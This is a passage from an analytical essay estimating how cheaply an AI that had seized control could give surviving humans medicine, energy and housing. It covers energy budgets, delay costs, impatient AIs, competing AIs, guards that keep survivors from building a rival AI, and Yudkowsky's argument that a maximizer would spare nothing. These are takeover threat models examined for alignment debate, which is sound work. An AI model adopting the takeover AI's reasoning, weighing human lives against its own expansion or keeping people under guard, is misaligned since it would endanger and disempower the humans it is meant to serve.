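The finding is also a long way from a treatment. Human scientists at Anthropic's laboratory found that an infecting virus copies the repeats into short pieces of RNA, but nobody knows what the system does, and there is no evidence that it edits genes. Research on it is roughly where CRISPR research was in the 1980s. Amodei's forecast depends on AI shortening the next stage, which took 25 years for CRISPR, and a 21-hour search cannot show whether it will.

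Anthropic's 2026 *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most recent discoveries by AI have come in fields such as mathematics, where checking an answer is relatively fast. Current models also fall short of the workers Shulman described. In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six models on its own work tasks, and none met its standard for an employee. A superintelligence would meet that standard by definition, but its experiments would still have to wait for cells to grow.

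### Biology an AI would learn anyway

Some of this research would happen even if the AI never treated a patient. Companies and universities are already paying for part of it, and an AI that took over would inherit their data and any cures they had found. It might then continue the research for its own reasons. Shulman points out that some complex living things copy themselves in days, so an AI that wanted its industry to grow quickly could learn a lot from how cells build things. It might also study human brains to predict or control people. Much of what it learned about genes, proteins and cells would be useful in medicine.

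The AI would have less reason of its own to find out which drugs damage an old person's liver after ten years, or why a treatment works for one patient and fails for another. If all the research would take resources D, and the AI would do a fraction f of it anyway, then caring for the survivors adds only (1 − f)D. With f at 90%, the added research falls tenfold. That makes little difference to a resource share that is already 10⁻³⁹ or less. It also does little to shorten the survivors' wait, because the remaining tenth would include most of the human trials.

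An AI that wanted to understand human biology but did not care about the surviving humans could store tissue samples and brain scans and study them a million years later. The knowledge would be just as useful to it then, but the survivors would be long dead. So even if the AI would eventually learn most of the biology for its own purposes, to help the survivors it would still have to spend resources on human trials and on doing the rest of the work within their lifetimes.

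## The running cost of health and plenty for ten billion people

Once a superintelligence has found a cure, it still has to make the medicine, treat every patient, and feed and house people for as long as they live. This work recurs every year, and the simplest way to estimate the resources it takes is to multiply the power one person needs by ten billion.

Ten billion is close to what demographers expect without a takeover. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), still the current edition in late 2026, projects growth from 8.2 billion people in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The peak may be lower and come sooner: the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author put it at 9 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). A takeover that killed half of all people would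 halve the running cost, but differences of this size hardly affect the result.

### Food, shelter and comfort

Supporting ten billion people takes at least the 1,000 gigawatts (10¹² watts) that their bodies burn, in line with Yudkowsky's figure of 800 gigawatts for eight billion people. Farms, kitchens and heated houses use much more power than that.

*Providing decent living with minimum energy*, by Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, is one of several estimates of how much energy people need to live decently. It starts from a list of basic material needs and models the energy required to meet them. *How Much Power Do We Need?* gives the result as 485 watts per person, nearly five times what the body burns. That allows for some meat and an occasional flight. It also includes the energy used to make things, so a refrigerator that lasts 14 years adds a fourteenth of its manufacturing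 energy to each year's total. The figure is low partly because the model assumes everyone has a well-insulated home and an efficient heat pump.

A separate estimate is almost the same. Sun-Connect's *Is fighting poverty compatible with fighting climate change* reports that a decent life for everyone in 2050 would take about 156 exajoules a year (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). That is a steady 4.9 trillion watts, or roughly 500 watts per person.

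Both estimates are for final energy, the energy that reaches homes, vehicles and factories. They exclude losses in power stations and refineries, so the full supply would have to be somewhat larger. They also depend on people sharing energy fairly evenly. If some people use much more than they need, the total must be higher for the poorest to have enough. Millward-Hopkins, in *Inequality can double the energy required to secure universal decent living*, found that this effect can double the energy required. An AI that supplied each person directly could avoid most of that extra energy use.

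Decent living is a low bar for "material plenty", which could reasonably mean living like people in rich countries today. According to a 2020 summary of the Millward-Hopkins study by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, the countries that use the most energy per person could cut their use by nearly 95% and still provide decent living standards. If the 485 watts needed for decent living is about 5% of what these countries use now, they use nearly 10,000 watts per person. The estimates below use that figure for plenty.

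For health alone, 10,000 watts per person looks generous. Energy Connects' *World Doesn’t Need More Energy to End Poverty, Study Says* describes a comparison of about 140 countries. Life expectancy, infant mortality and most other measures improved with energy use, but the gains leveled off before use reached the world average of 79 billion joules per person per year, or 2,500 watts. The comparison reflects only present medicine, so it can't show how much power a treatment for aging would use.

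### Treatment

Modern medicine is expensive mainly because it takes so much skilled work. If the United States spends about $15,000 per person per year on health care, nearly a fifth of its economy, the same care for ten billion people would cost $150 trillion a year at US prices. That is more than the whole world economy now produces.

The energy is much easier to find. If American health care used energy in proportion to its share of the economy, it would take a little under 2,000 of the 10,000 watts. The true figure is probably lower, because so much of the money pays doctors, nurses and administrators. The 10,000 watts already includes this energy, since national energy figures cover hospitals and drug factories.

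An AI could replace most of the paid work with machines. If every survivor had a machine doctor running continuously on 20 watts, the power a human brain uses, ten billion of them would draw 2 × 10¹¹ watts, or 1% of humanity's present power supply. At the 1,000 watts assumed earlier for present hardware, they would draw half of that supply. Nursing and surgery also need robots. One 1,000-watt robot for every ten people would add 100 watts per person.

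Life extension might also need machinery inside the patient. The most detailed estimates for this come from *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999), which describes hypothetical medical robots roughly a micron (a thousandth of a millimeter) across, small enough to travel in the blood and work inside cells. Nobody has built one, but we can estimate how much power they could safely use, because all of it ends up as heat in the patient.

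Freitas suggests a limit of 100 watts for all the robots in a body, which would double the heat the body normally produces. A person exercising as hard as possible gives off about 1,600 watts, and their core temperature rises by about 3.5 degrees Celsius. In proportion, 100 watts would add at most 0.2 degrees, much less than the normal daily variation of about one degree. Robots crowded into one small organ would need a lower limit, and Freitas suggests a tenth of a watt for the thyroid gland.

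Fuel may be a tighter constraint than heat. If the robots burned glucose from the blood, running them at 100 watts would use about 2,000 kilocalories a day, so the patient would have to eat roughly twice as much. Freitas thinks this is close to the most people could conveniently sustain.

At 10 picowatts (trillionths of a watt) each, the 100 watts would power 10¹³ microscopic robots. *Chemical Power for Microscopic Robots in Capillaries* (Hogg and Freitas, 2009) models robots on the walls of the smallest blood vessels, using glucose from the blood and oxygen from passing red cells, and finds that each could produce up to several tens of picowatts. If each robot fills a cubic micron and is as dense as water, together they weigh 10 grams.

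Making the medical robots would take very little additional power. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* estimates that a primitive molecular assembler, a machine that builds things out of individual molecules, would use up to 1.5 × 10¹⁰ joules per kilogram to copy itself. If the robots took as much energy to make, replacing all 10 grams of them every year would take an average of about 5 watts.

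None of this shows that 10¹³ robots could stop a person aging. Even the safety limits are still being worked out, and Freitas published another paper on them in 2025, *Safe Bloodstream Concentration Limits for Microscale Nanorobots*. The design hardly affects the cost estimate, though, because any treatment that runs inside the body for centuries has to release little enough heat for the patient to stay well. That limits it to something like 100 watts, or 1% of the budget for plenty.

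### Guards

Surviving humans could also build a rival superintelligence. In the exchange with Christiano, Soares argued that killing humans would be much easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this. A commenter replied that an AI could keep several superintelligent guards for each human without using much energy compared with the human's own metabolism. The same guards could run the survivors' homes and the machinery around them.

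The comparison with metabolism holds only if the AI's computers are about as efficient as brains. Five guards at 20 watts each would use 100 watts, as much as the body of the person they were guarding. At 1,000 watts each, they would use 5,000 watts, fifty times as much. A superintelligent guard might also need far more computation than a brain, and nobody knows how much.

The commenter's larger point, that the guards would use much less than a trillionth of the AI's resources, holds even with much worse hardware. At 1,000 watts each, five guards per person would use 5 × 10¹³ watts in all, about an eighth of a trillionth of the Sun's output. Five guards per person is also probably too many. People would need advanced chips and a lot of electricity to build a rival, and a few thousand factories and power lines are easier to watch than ten billion people.

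Care could make the guards' job harder, because someone with a private laboratory, plenty of power and 1,400 years to plan is a more serious threat than someone in a shelter. An AI could reduce the risk by handing out finished goods and keeping the factories for itself. This would use almost no energy, but it would make the survivors permanently dependent on the AI.

### The total

Rich-country living takes about 10,000 watts per person, including medicine at today's standard. Medical robots add 100 watts, nursing robots 100, and a doctor and five guards between 120 and 6,000, for a total of between 10,300 and 16,200 watts. A superintelligence could probably provide the same comforts with less energy than rich countries now use, given the savings from insulation and heat pumps in the decent-living studies. So 10,000 watts is a reasonable round figure for the total.

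| Standard of living | Watts per person | Watts for ten billion people | Compared with present world power use | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy for the body alone | 100 | 10¹² | 5% | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Decent living | 485 | 4.9 × 10¹² | 24% | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Present world average | 2,500 | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 1.25 times | 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Rich-country living with advanced medicine | 10,000 | 10¹⁴ | 5 times | 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ |
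| Ten times that | 100,000 | 10¹⁵ | 50 times | 2.6 × 10⁻¹² |

An AI that had just taken over could provide decent living standards for everyone with about a quarter of the power now available. To provide 10,000 watts per person, it would first have to increase the supply fivefold.

Freitas estimates that all the plants on Earth, including those in the oceans, store energy from sunlight at a rate of about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ watts. The survivors would use 10¹⁴ watts, or about 70% as much. Their use would be only 0.06% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, 2.5 × 10⁻²⁴ of the Milky Way's starlight, and 2.5 × 10⁻³³ of the reachable universe's starlight.

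### A thousand tonnes each

Survivors would need matter as well as energy. If the AI allowed each person 1,000 tonnes, far more than a family house weighs, to cover a home and a share of the roads, farms, hospitals and machines, ten billion people would need 10¹⁶ kilograms, under two billionths of Earth's mass. That much rock, at three tonnes per cubic meter, would fill a cube 15 kilometers on each side. Some rare metals could run short long before the common elements did, so the AI would have to choose its materials carefully.

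Turning that much rock into useful things could take more energy than everything else in the budget. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* cites estimates for advanced manufacturing that run from about 10⁵ joules per kilogram, for factories that waste almost nothing, to 10⁸ for products that need a lot of chemistry. At the higher figure, 1,000 tonnes takes 10¹⁴ joules, which is more than a 10,000-watt budget supplies in 300 years. If people replaced all their goods every 50 years, manufacturing would average 63,000 watts per person at the higher figure and 63 watts at the lower.

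The factor of a thousand between those two figures is the largest uncertainty in the per-person budget. An AI limited to one planet would have to make goods durable, recycle them or hand them out slowly. An AI with a Dyson swarm could ignore the problem, since even the higher figure comes to 10²⁴ joules for everyone, which the Sun emits in less than three milliseconds.

### Waste heat

On Earth, heat would become a problem long before energy ran out. Nearly all the power people use ends up as heat, which Earth can get rid of only by radiating it into space. If ten billion people each used 100,000 watts, they would release 10¹⁵ watts of heat, or about 2 watts for each of the 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square meters of Earth's surface.

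Freitas puts the limit on Earth's power use at 10¹⁵ watts, which he calls a fairly liberal estimate. He mentions speculation by climatologists that twice as much might melt the polar ice caps. He also thinks people might insist on a much stricter limit of about 10¹³ watts, close to the world's energy use when he was writing. Under that limit, ten billion people would have 1,000 watts each, enough to live decently but only a tenth of what they would need for plenty.

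If each extra watt per square meter eventually raises the surface temperature by 0.8 degrees Celsius, which is near the middle of climate scientists' estimates, then 100,000 watts per person would warm Earth by about 1.6 degrees, and 10,000 watts by about 0.16 degrees. Warming of 1.6 degrees would be a serious change to the climate, but people could live with 0.16 degrees.

Solar panels on the ground add much less heat than fusion reactors or power beamed down from orbit, because most of the sunlight that hits them would have warmed the ground anyway. But they need a lot of land. If panels average 50 watts per square meter over day and night, supplying each person with 10,000 watts takes 200 square meters of panels. For ten billion people, that is two million square kilometers, about the area of Mexico. At 100,000 watts per person, the panels would cover an area larger than Russia.

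The AI could offset the extra 2 watts per square meter by shading the planet from orbit. By Freitas's figures for sunlight and reflection, Earth absorbs an average of about 240 watts per square meter, so the shade would have to block 0.8% of sunlight. Freitas rejects giant orbital sunshades because he thinks they would devastate photosynthesis without removing much heat at the surface. That seems too strong for small amounts of shade, but it does apply if people are much wealthier. At a million watts per person, the shade would have to block 8% of sunlight, and at ten million more than 80%, which would kill most plants.

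Any further heat has to be released away from Earth. An AI could move its factories into space and send the products down, but falling objects heat the air. A kilogram that falls to Earth from far away releases 6.3 × 10⁷ joules (surface gravity times Earth's radius). Landing 1,000 tonnes for each person every 50 years would release an average of 40,000 watts per person, four times the rest of their energy budget. Heavy goods would have to be made from Earth's rock, or the people who wanted them would have to live in space.

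Freitas sees expansion into space as the only lasting way around the limit. Getting rid of heat there is fairly simple. A surface at 27 degrees Celsius radiates about 460 watts per square meter, so someone using 100,000 watts would need about 220 square meters of radiator, a bit less than a tennis court. Moving people there would take little energy. Lifting a 70-kilogram person out of Earth's gravity takes at least 4.4 × 10⁹ joules, the energy a 10,000-watt budget provides in five days. A launch system that wasted 99% of its energy would need about 500 days of that budget.

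The walls of a space home would take the most material, because they would have to block cosmic radiation. On Earth, about ten tonnes of air above every square meter of ground do this. With the same mass of rock per square meter, a person's 1,000 tonnes would cover only 100 square meters of wall and leave nothing for the rest of the home. Even if space homes took ten times as much material, the total would be 10¹⁷ kilograms, less than 0.000002% of Earth's mass. People might not want to leave Earth, though, and this would be a grim form of abundance if an AI forced them to.

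### Longer lives and more children

Someone who lives for 1,400 years at 10,000 watts uses 4.4 × 10¹⁴ joules. For ten billion people the total is 4.4 × 10²⁴ joules, which the Sun emits in about a hundredth of a second. Longer lives do not in themselves raise annual energy use, which depends on how many people are alive. A constant population of ten billion, at 10,000 watts each, uses the same power whether people live for 75 years or 1,400.

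The cost rises if people stop dying and keep having children. UN projections don't help much here because they assume ordinary lifespans, with a global life expectancy of about 77 in 2054. Even the longest-range forecasts cover only a small part of a much longer life. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes a study that runs to 2300. Someone with 1,400 years left to live in 2026 would have lived about a fifth of those years by then.

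If the number of births each year stays the same, the population eventually settles at that number multiplied by life expectancy. With 100 million births a year, somewhat fewer than now, and the 0.07% annual risk of death that Bostrom used, ten billion people would become 19 billion after a century, pass 100 billion after some 1,600 years, and eventually level off at about 140 billion. At 10,000 watts each, 100 billion people would produce 10¹⁵ watts of heat, which is Freitas's limit for Earth.

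Births may well fall instead. According to the UN Population Division, women had an average of 2.3 children in 2024, down from 3.3 in 1990. 红星新闻 reports that Fernández-Villaverde's estimate for 2026 is about 2.2 or lower, which may already be too few to replace the population. If each generation is smaller than the last, the total population has a ceiling even if nobody ever dies. If each were 80% the size of the one before, all the generations together would add up to five times the first.

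That ceiling depends on people continuing to have children only in the first few decades of their lives. Medicine that kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old might keep them fertile too. If every couple had one child every fifty years, which is very slow by present standards, and kept doing so for centuries, there would be one birth a year for every hundred people. With so few deaths, the population would grow by about 0.9% a year.

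Steady growth of that kind overwhelms any budget. Start with 10¹⁴ watts and let the number of people grow by 1% a year, with each still using 10,000 watts. The power they need after t years is

10¹⁴ × 1.01ᵗ watts.

At this rate, power use would pass Freitas's heat limit after about 230 years and reach the Sun's entire output after about 2,900, or little more than two 1,400-year lifetimes. It would match the output of the whole Milky Way after about 5,500 years if the growth could continue, but it could not, because light takes far longer than that to cross the galaxy. The growth would have to slow down, or people would have to live on less.

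Even if the population grew by only 0.1% a year, the survivors and their descendants would need the Sun's full output after about 29,000 years, which is short compared with the billions of years an AI might plan for. A rising standard of living would have the same effect. If the population stayed at ten billion and each person's power use rose by 2% a year, the total would reach the Sun's output in under 1,500 years.

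So care is "nearly free" only if something limits total energy use. An AI could limit births, or it could fix the energy budget and let people decide how many of them would share it. A trillionth of the Sun's output would support 38 billion people at 10,000 watts each, or 380 billion at 1,000 watts, which is still twice the decent-living figure. At 1% annual growth, a budget a thousand times larger would last only about 700 years longer.

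The AI might also promise care only to the people who were alive at the takeover. The total energy needed would then be limited, because no more of them can be born. Caring for all ten billion would take the 4.4 × 10²⁴ joules already calculated, or roughly 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ of the energy that the stars of the reachable universe would release in ten billion years. The survivors would presumably want their children cared for too, and unless they agreed to limit their population or energy use, nobody could say in advance how much energy that would take.

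## The cost of delay when care is given early

Ten billion people living on 10,000 watts each would use 2.5 × 10⁻³³ of the starlight in the reachable universe. A patient AI that planned to settle other galaxies would lose far more through delay. At the rate L, 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the reachable universe per year, it would lose the equivalent of the Sun's entire output by starting its expansion 1.5 milliseconds late. Caring for humans would therefore set such an AI back mainly by slowing its construction of the first factories, solar collectors and probes.

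### The delay from keeping people alive

An AI that built its industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, so it would have to slow down a little to let people live. In 2023 Christiano guessed that the delay would be more like a month than a year. At the rate L, a month's delay loses 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹, or one part in 60 billion, which is within his range of a billionth to a trillionth. Losing a billionth would take five years of delay, and losing a trillionth would take less than two days. Christiano added that anyone who expects AI to transform the world very abruptly should think of the delay in hours or days.

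Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research essay on deaths from a takeover, gave similar figures in 2025. In Greenblatt's scenario, the AI would grow at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, move people into them, and then resume growing. It would pause along the way where its pollution would otherwise kill people. This would probably take less than a month. Leaving Earth intact would be slower because the AI would have to do more of its early building in space, but Greenblatt expected this to add less than three years and probably less than one. A three-year delay would lose only 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

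Uploading everyone would take even fewer resources, perhaps a trillionth, because the AI would only have to scan people's brains before they died. Greenblatt counts uploading as death for anyone who would object to it on reflection.

In a later exchange with readers, Greenblatt wrote that a patient AI would lose a negligible amount by giving humans an entire star after a few decades, compared with what it would lose from the initial delay. This is consistent with the figures above, by which a month's delay loses nearly two billion times as much as one star is worth, provided the AI doesn't prefer resources close to Earth.

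These are informed guesses about survival alone.

### What care adds to the delay

Suppose that an AI's growth depends only on how large its economy already is and how much of its output it reinvests. If it diverts a fraction f of the output that would have gone into growth, it grows at 1 − f times its normal speed. After t years it has come as far as it would otherwise have come in (1 − f)t years, so it is ft years behind. It stays that far behind after the diversion ends, and its probes leave ft years late:

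share lost ≈ f × t × L.

The doubling time doesn't appear in the formula, so an economy that doubles every month falls behind by the same ft years as one that doubles every year, although it gives away far more along the way.

We can check the rule against a model of a fully automated economy. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) builds one from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If robots did all the work and the economy reinvested everything, output would double roughly every year. If it reinvested half, output would double every 20 months. The rule predicts 24 months, so it may slightly overstate the delay, but it would match the model exactly if "roughly every year" meant every ten months.

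Now suppose the AI diverts 10% of its output to care for two years. It falls behind by 0.2 years, or 73 days, and loses

0.1 × 2 × 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 4 × 10⁻¹¹

of the reachable universe. At Ord's rate of three galaxies a year, that is about six tenths of a galaxy. It is also 1.6 × 10²² times the energy share of 2.5 × 10⁻³³, even though that share covers care for as long as the stars shine and the diversion lasts only two years.

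Even an AI that gave people half of its output for ten years would fall only five years behind and lose a billionth, which is the top of Christiano's range for survival alone.

### How quickly the diverted fraction shrinks

People's needs stay roughly constant while the AI's economy grows, so f should fall every year, at a rate that depends on the economy's doubling time. Binder's estimate of about a year assumes no new technology. With construction lags, the doubling time is still well under two years, and without fossil fuels it is closer to two. Growth would be slower at the start because robots and the machine tools to make them are scarce. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

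Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) suggests that with the best possible technology, an economy might double in weeks. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* reports that robot production now doubles about every three years on average. Output of humanoid robots has been doubling every six months, but factories made only about 16,000 of them in 2025. Those factories depend on human workers and customers, so their growth is weak evidence of how fast an AI that needed neither could expand production.

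For the estimates below, assume that the AI's power supply starts at 2 × 10¹³ watts and would double every year if it diverted nothing. Care takes a fixed amount of power, starting at a fraction f₀ of the supply. The power left over for growth then doubles every year, and the total delay comes to

−log₂(1 − f₀) years.

If care takes half the power supply at first, the AI has half as much left to grow with and ends up exactly one year behind. For small initial fractions f₀, the delay is about 1.44 × f₀ years, however long the care continues.

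Decent living for ten billion people would take about 24% of the supply on the first day. Providing it from that day on would delay expansion by just under five months and lose 8 × 10⁻¹¹. If the first two doublings took four years and two years, as Binder expects for electricity, the delay would be about 14 months. Some of this belongs under the cost of survival, since people in shelters also need food.

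The delay also has a rough upper limit. Binder estimates that people now consume about four fifths of what the economy produces. An AI that let them keep consuming that much, and used only the remaining fifth for growth, would fall 2.3 years behind. The true delay would be shorter, because much of what now supplies consumers, such as restaurant kitchens, would be of little use for making machine tools or building factories.

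Finding the cures adds less delay. The earlier estimate for research was ten million machines, each with a laboratory, working for 100 years. To finish in ten years, the AI would need 100 million machines and as many laboratories. Together they would draw about 1.1 × 10¹² watts, or 5.5% of the initial supply, which amounts to a delay of one month. Chips could be a tighter limit than power in the first year, so the AI might have to start with fewer machines and add more as its factories grew.

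Much of the abundance would have to wait in any case. Giving each person ten thousand watts would take five times the present power supply, and Binder estimates that giving everyone a wealthy American's standard of living would take more than ten times today's physical output. An automated economy of today's size that reinvested everything would reach ten times that output in about 3.3 years. If it gave people half of its output from the start, they would receive that much only after about seven years. So even an AI devoted to human comfort would have reason to put growth first, as long as people had enough to live on in the meantime.

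### Waiting until care is cheap

An AI could reduce the delay to almost nothing by postponing advanced care until its expansion was well under way. But Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other causes, or about 62 million a year. That is about 0.8% of the population. (The 2.5% used earlier comes from treating 40 remaining years of life as a constant yearly risk, which overstates deaths in the near future.)

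The table compares different times at which an AI could begin providing 10,000 watts per person, including power for advanced medicine. It leaves out the cost of any earlier care and assumes that people keep dying at today's rate until then.

| AI's power supply when full care begins | Years after takeover | Fraction diverted at first | Total delay | Share lost | Deaths before then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
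| 10 times today's | 3.3 | 50% | 1 year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 210 million |
| 50 times today's | 5.6 | 10% | 8 weeks | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 350 million |
| 500 times today's | 9 | 1% | 5 days | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 560 million |
| The Sun's full output | 44 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 12 millionths of a second | 8 × 10⁻²³ | 2.7 billion |

Power use on Earth can rise to about the level in the 50-fold row before waste heat becomes dangerous. Beyond that, the AI would have to do most of its growing in space, and Greenblatt estimated that this would delay it by less than three years.

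Starting care in year 9 instead of year 44 would save over two billion people, and the AI would lose about a seventh of a Sun for each of them. Starting at 5.6 years would save another 200 million or so, at a loss of about 14 Suns each. These losses are absurdly large by human standards, but the second step would use up less than 3 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reachable universe in total.

Biology limits how much an AI could gain by providing full care early. If Amodei is right that even powerful AI would need five to ten years for most of the cures, full care in year 3.3 would give people better houses and nursing but few of the treatments that would keep them alive. By the time those treatments were ready, full care would divert between 1% and 10% of the AI's supply. An AI willing to wait could therefore treat people as soon as it knew how and be delayed by a few days to a few weeks, plus the month for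 research. Faster growth would shorten the delay. With monthly doublings, diverting 10% would set the AI back less than five days.

People who died before the cures arrived might still have a chance if the AI preserved their bodies at very low temperatures. Nobody has revived a person preserved this way, and freezing damages tissue, so this would work only if a superintelligence could eventually repair the damage. As a rough guess, it would take a billion joules to cool a body to the temperature of liquid nitrogen and 50 watts to keep it there. Cooling 170,000 bodies a day would then take two billion watts, a ten-thousandth of the initial power supply, and the power needed for storage would grow by about three billion watts each year. With the supply doubling yearly, the whole program would delay expansion by about four hours.

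Labor would be harder to find than power in the first years. If each death required a day's work from ten workers, the program would need 1.7 million workers. Few robots would be available, but there would be plenty of unemployed people. Preservation would do little for someone whose body nobody found for a week, or who had already lost most of their memories to dementia, and some people would refuse it.

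Everyone in storage would depend on the AI keeping its promise decades later. Greenblatt observes that people and organizations almost never do a good job on tiny priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to their main work, and an AI might likewise never get around to keeping its promise. He thinks this is unlikely for an AI that can run a vast industrial expansion. I think this promise would be especially easy to forget because frozen patients can't complain.

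### Impatient AIs

The loss is this small only for an AI that values resources equally whenever they arrive. If it discounts the future at a rate r per year, each year of delay also makes everything it will ever own worth less to it now, and the cost becomes roughly

f × t × (L + r).

If the AI discounts the future by one part in a million per year, it loses 2 × 10⁻⁷ of what it values by diverting 10% of its resources for two years. That is 5,000 times the patient AI's loss. At 3% per year, which Bostrom uses as a middle discount rate for people, it loses 0.6%. Greenblatt lists this kind of impatience among the reasons a very slight wish to keep people alive might not be enough, and gives the example of an AI that would lose much more than a millionth of what it values from a month's delay.

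An AI that discounts the future at 3% would place no value on distant galaxies, so its total resources would be little more than the Sun's output over the next century or so. Even then, care would use only about a trillionth of that energy. The AI would lose billions of times more from the delay that early care causes, so if it cared only slightly about people, it would probably let them wait until the Dyson swarm was built. Preserving the dying until then would take about one part in 70,000 of its total.

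Impatient AIs may be responsible for fewer takeovers. As Greenblatt points out, an impatient AI has less to gain from a takeover whose benefits come slowly, and more reason to accept a deal with humans now. Some AIs might act as if they were impatient for other reasons. Christiano mentions the case of an AI that wants to turn Earth in particular into a data center. Such an AI would mind giving up Earth far more than losing galaxies.

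### AIs in a race

Competition raises the cost much more than cosmic expansion does. Suppose two equal AIs double their output every year, and one begins full care when that takes 10% of its power supply. It then has 10% less power for growth than its rival, and it stays about 10% smaller from then on, however fast both grow. If they end up dividing the reachable universe in proportion to their size, the AI giving care gets 47.4% instead of half. It loses about 5% of what it would otherwise have owned, more than a billion times the loss to an AI with no rivals. If it had started when care took half its supply, it would have lost a third.

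It could do worse if growth speeds up as economies get larger. Forethought models this with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is starting output and k sets the pace. Output heads toward infinity at a particular date, which no real economy could do, but the formula shows how a small lead might become overwhelming. If two AIs started level and one kept diverting 10%, it would have grown only tenfold by the date its rival's output ran off the chart. In Forethought's version the competitors are countries, and the leader eventually produces over 99% of the world's output.

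A race for the Sun's energy could be similar. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* estimates that a Dyson swarm would grow to about 80 times its original area in four years, so a rival starting then would have to launch 80 times as much to catch up. An AI could also put its collectors closer to the Sun and shade everybody else's. The estimate comes from an unpublished model, and the essay acknowledges that competition after superintelligence is hard to predict. Even so, an AI in such a race would have a strong reason to leave hospitals until later.

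Christiano considered conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A head start of a few days adds almost nothing to the total resources the AIs can own, but it can greatly change each one's share. Soares expected less conflict because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive lead before a long contest over resources began.

Several things could make a race less harmful to people. Forethought finds that the spread of technology is the most convincing reason to doubt that a leader would outgrow everyone, since those behind can copy what the leader had to invent. Trade also helps, because trading partners grow together. An AI already far ahead could give up part of its lead. By Binder's figures, an AI with a two-year head start has four times its rival's production, and if it diverted 10% when full care began, it would still have about 3.6 times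 as much. The AIs could also agree to contribute the same fraction to care. None would then lose ground to the others, and their combined cost would fall back to f × t × L. They would have to trust or monitor one another, though, and AIs that could do so might not be racing at all.

### When growth and care need different things

All these estimates assume that the AI could freely redirect output from hospitals to factories. If one scarce input limits growth, f should be the fraction of that input used for care, which could be close to zero. In the comments under *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, its author suggests that a Dyson swarm might have to wait for a rare material for onboard computers, or for argon to fuel its thrusters. Survivors could eat, heat their homes and see a doctor without using much of either.

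Binder's model supports the same conclusion. In it, the fastest-growing economy consists of machinery, materials, energy and construction, and its growth doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters. An AI could leave human nurses and farmers at work in their existing buildings while its robots built factories elsewhere. But the humans and the AI would both want electricity, construction equipment and chips. Medical research would be especially hard to accommodate in the first year because, although it uses little power, it would compete for the chips the AI was using to design its factories.

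The AI might also have to wait for reasons unrelated to people. A patient AI would probably spend some time testing and improving its probes, since by Ord's figures a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes the probes even one part in five billion faster. If the tests took longer than building the launchers, the AI could divert some output to care in the meantime without delaying the launch.

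## When a maximizer would pay a very small cost

A patient AI with no rivals could give ten billion people food, homes and advanced medicine and lose at most about a billionth of the reachable universe. In 2024, Yudkowsky published the best-known argument that it might still not do so, and his argument applies however small the loss is.

### Seventy-seven dollars

Yudkowsky was answering people who argued that the solar system is so large that superintelligences would leave Earth alone. An AI that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth's sunlight by giving up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its income. Yudkowsky compares this to the wealth of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, which he puts at about $170 billion. The same fraction of that is $77, but Arnault won't send you $77 just because he has $170 billion. He could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, but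 Yudkowsky's point is that whether he spends it depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. A maximizer with no interest in humans would be stricter still, and wouldn't give up any income for them.

Random generosity wouldn't help either. If Arnault spent $77 at a time on random things, he would run out of money after 2.2 billion of them, and he has far more options than that. The same problem remains when each project takes a much smaller share of the available resources. The starlight of the reachable universe could power 4 × 10³² projects as large as caring for humans at 10,000 watts per person, but a plan with only 40 independent choices, each among ten options, has 10⁴⁰ versions. An AI that picked projects at random would almost certainly never get to human medicine.

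Several readers thought Arnault was a poor example. One estimated that he has given around $100 million to charity, over a million times the $77, so anyone who expected him to spare a little would have been right. Another argued that humans would be asking to keep something they already have, and that this is easier to grant than a gift to a stranger. On the other side, a commenter imagined a distant successor of today's models refusing to set aside an Earth for humans, because every generation of AI in between would want one too and had done more than humans to create that successor.

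A further reply was that humans already exist, so the AI has to decide what happens to them. This does weaken the point about countless other projects, since the AI never considers most possible projects. But it could consider the survivors carefully and still decide not to spend resources on them. Yudkowsky had also made clear that he was denying only that a powerful mind would give up part of its wealth for a goal it has no interest in, not that Arnault does good. The charity example involves a giver who is interested in the goal.

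### Why humans couldn't pay their own way

Humans might try to work for the AI in exchange for care. People who expect this often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky gives an example with two countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, they end up with the same food after 25 and 45 hours.

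The example assumes that both countries continue to exist and keep what they own. Horses had no such guarantee when cars arrived, and keeping them wasn't always worth the hay. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that you don't need to trade with people if you can force them to work or take their resources. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* points out that even in a free market, wages can fall below what a worker needs to live on.

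A person living decently uses 485 watts. If machines needed only 20 watts, as the brain does, the same power would run 24 of them. Working nonstop, they would do more than 100 human work-years of labor each year. Counting energy alone, a full-time human wage would then cover less than 1% of the worker's upkeep. With present hardware, at 1,000 watts per machine, the wage would cover about half.

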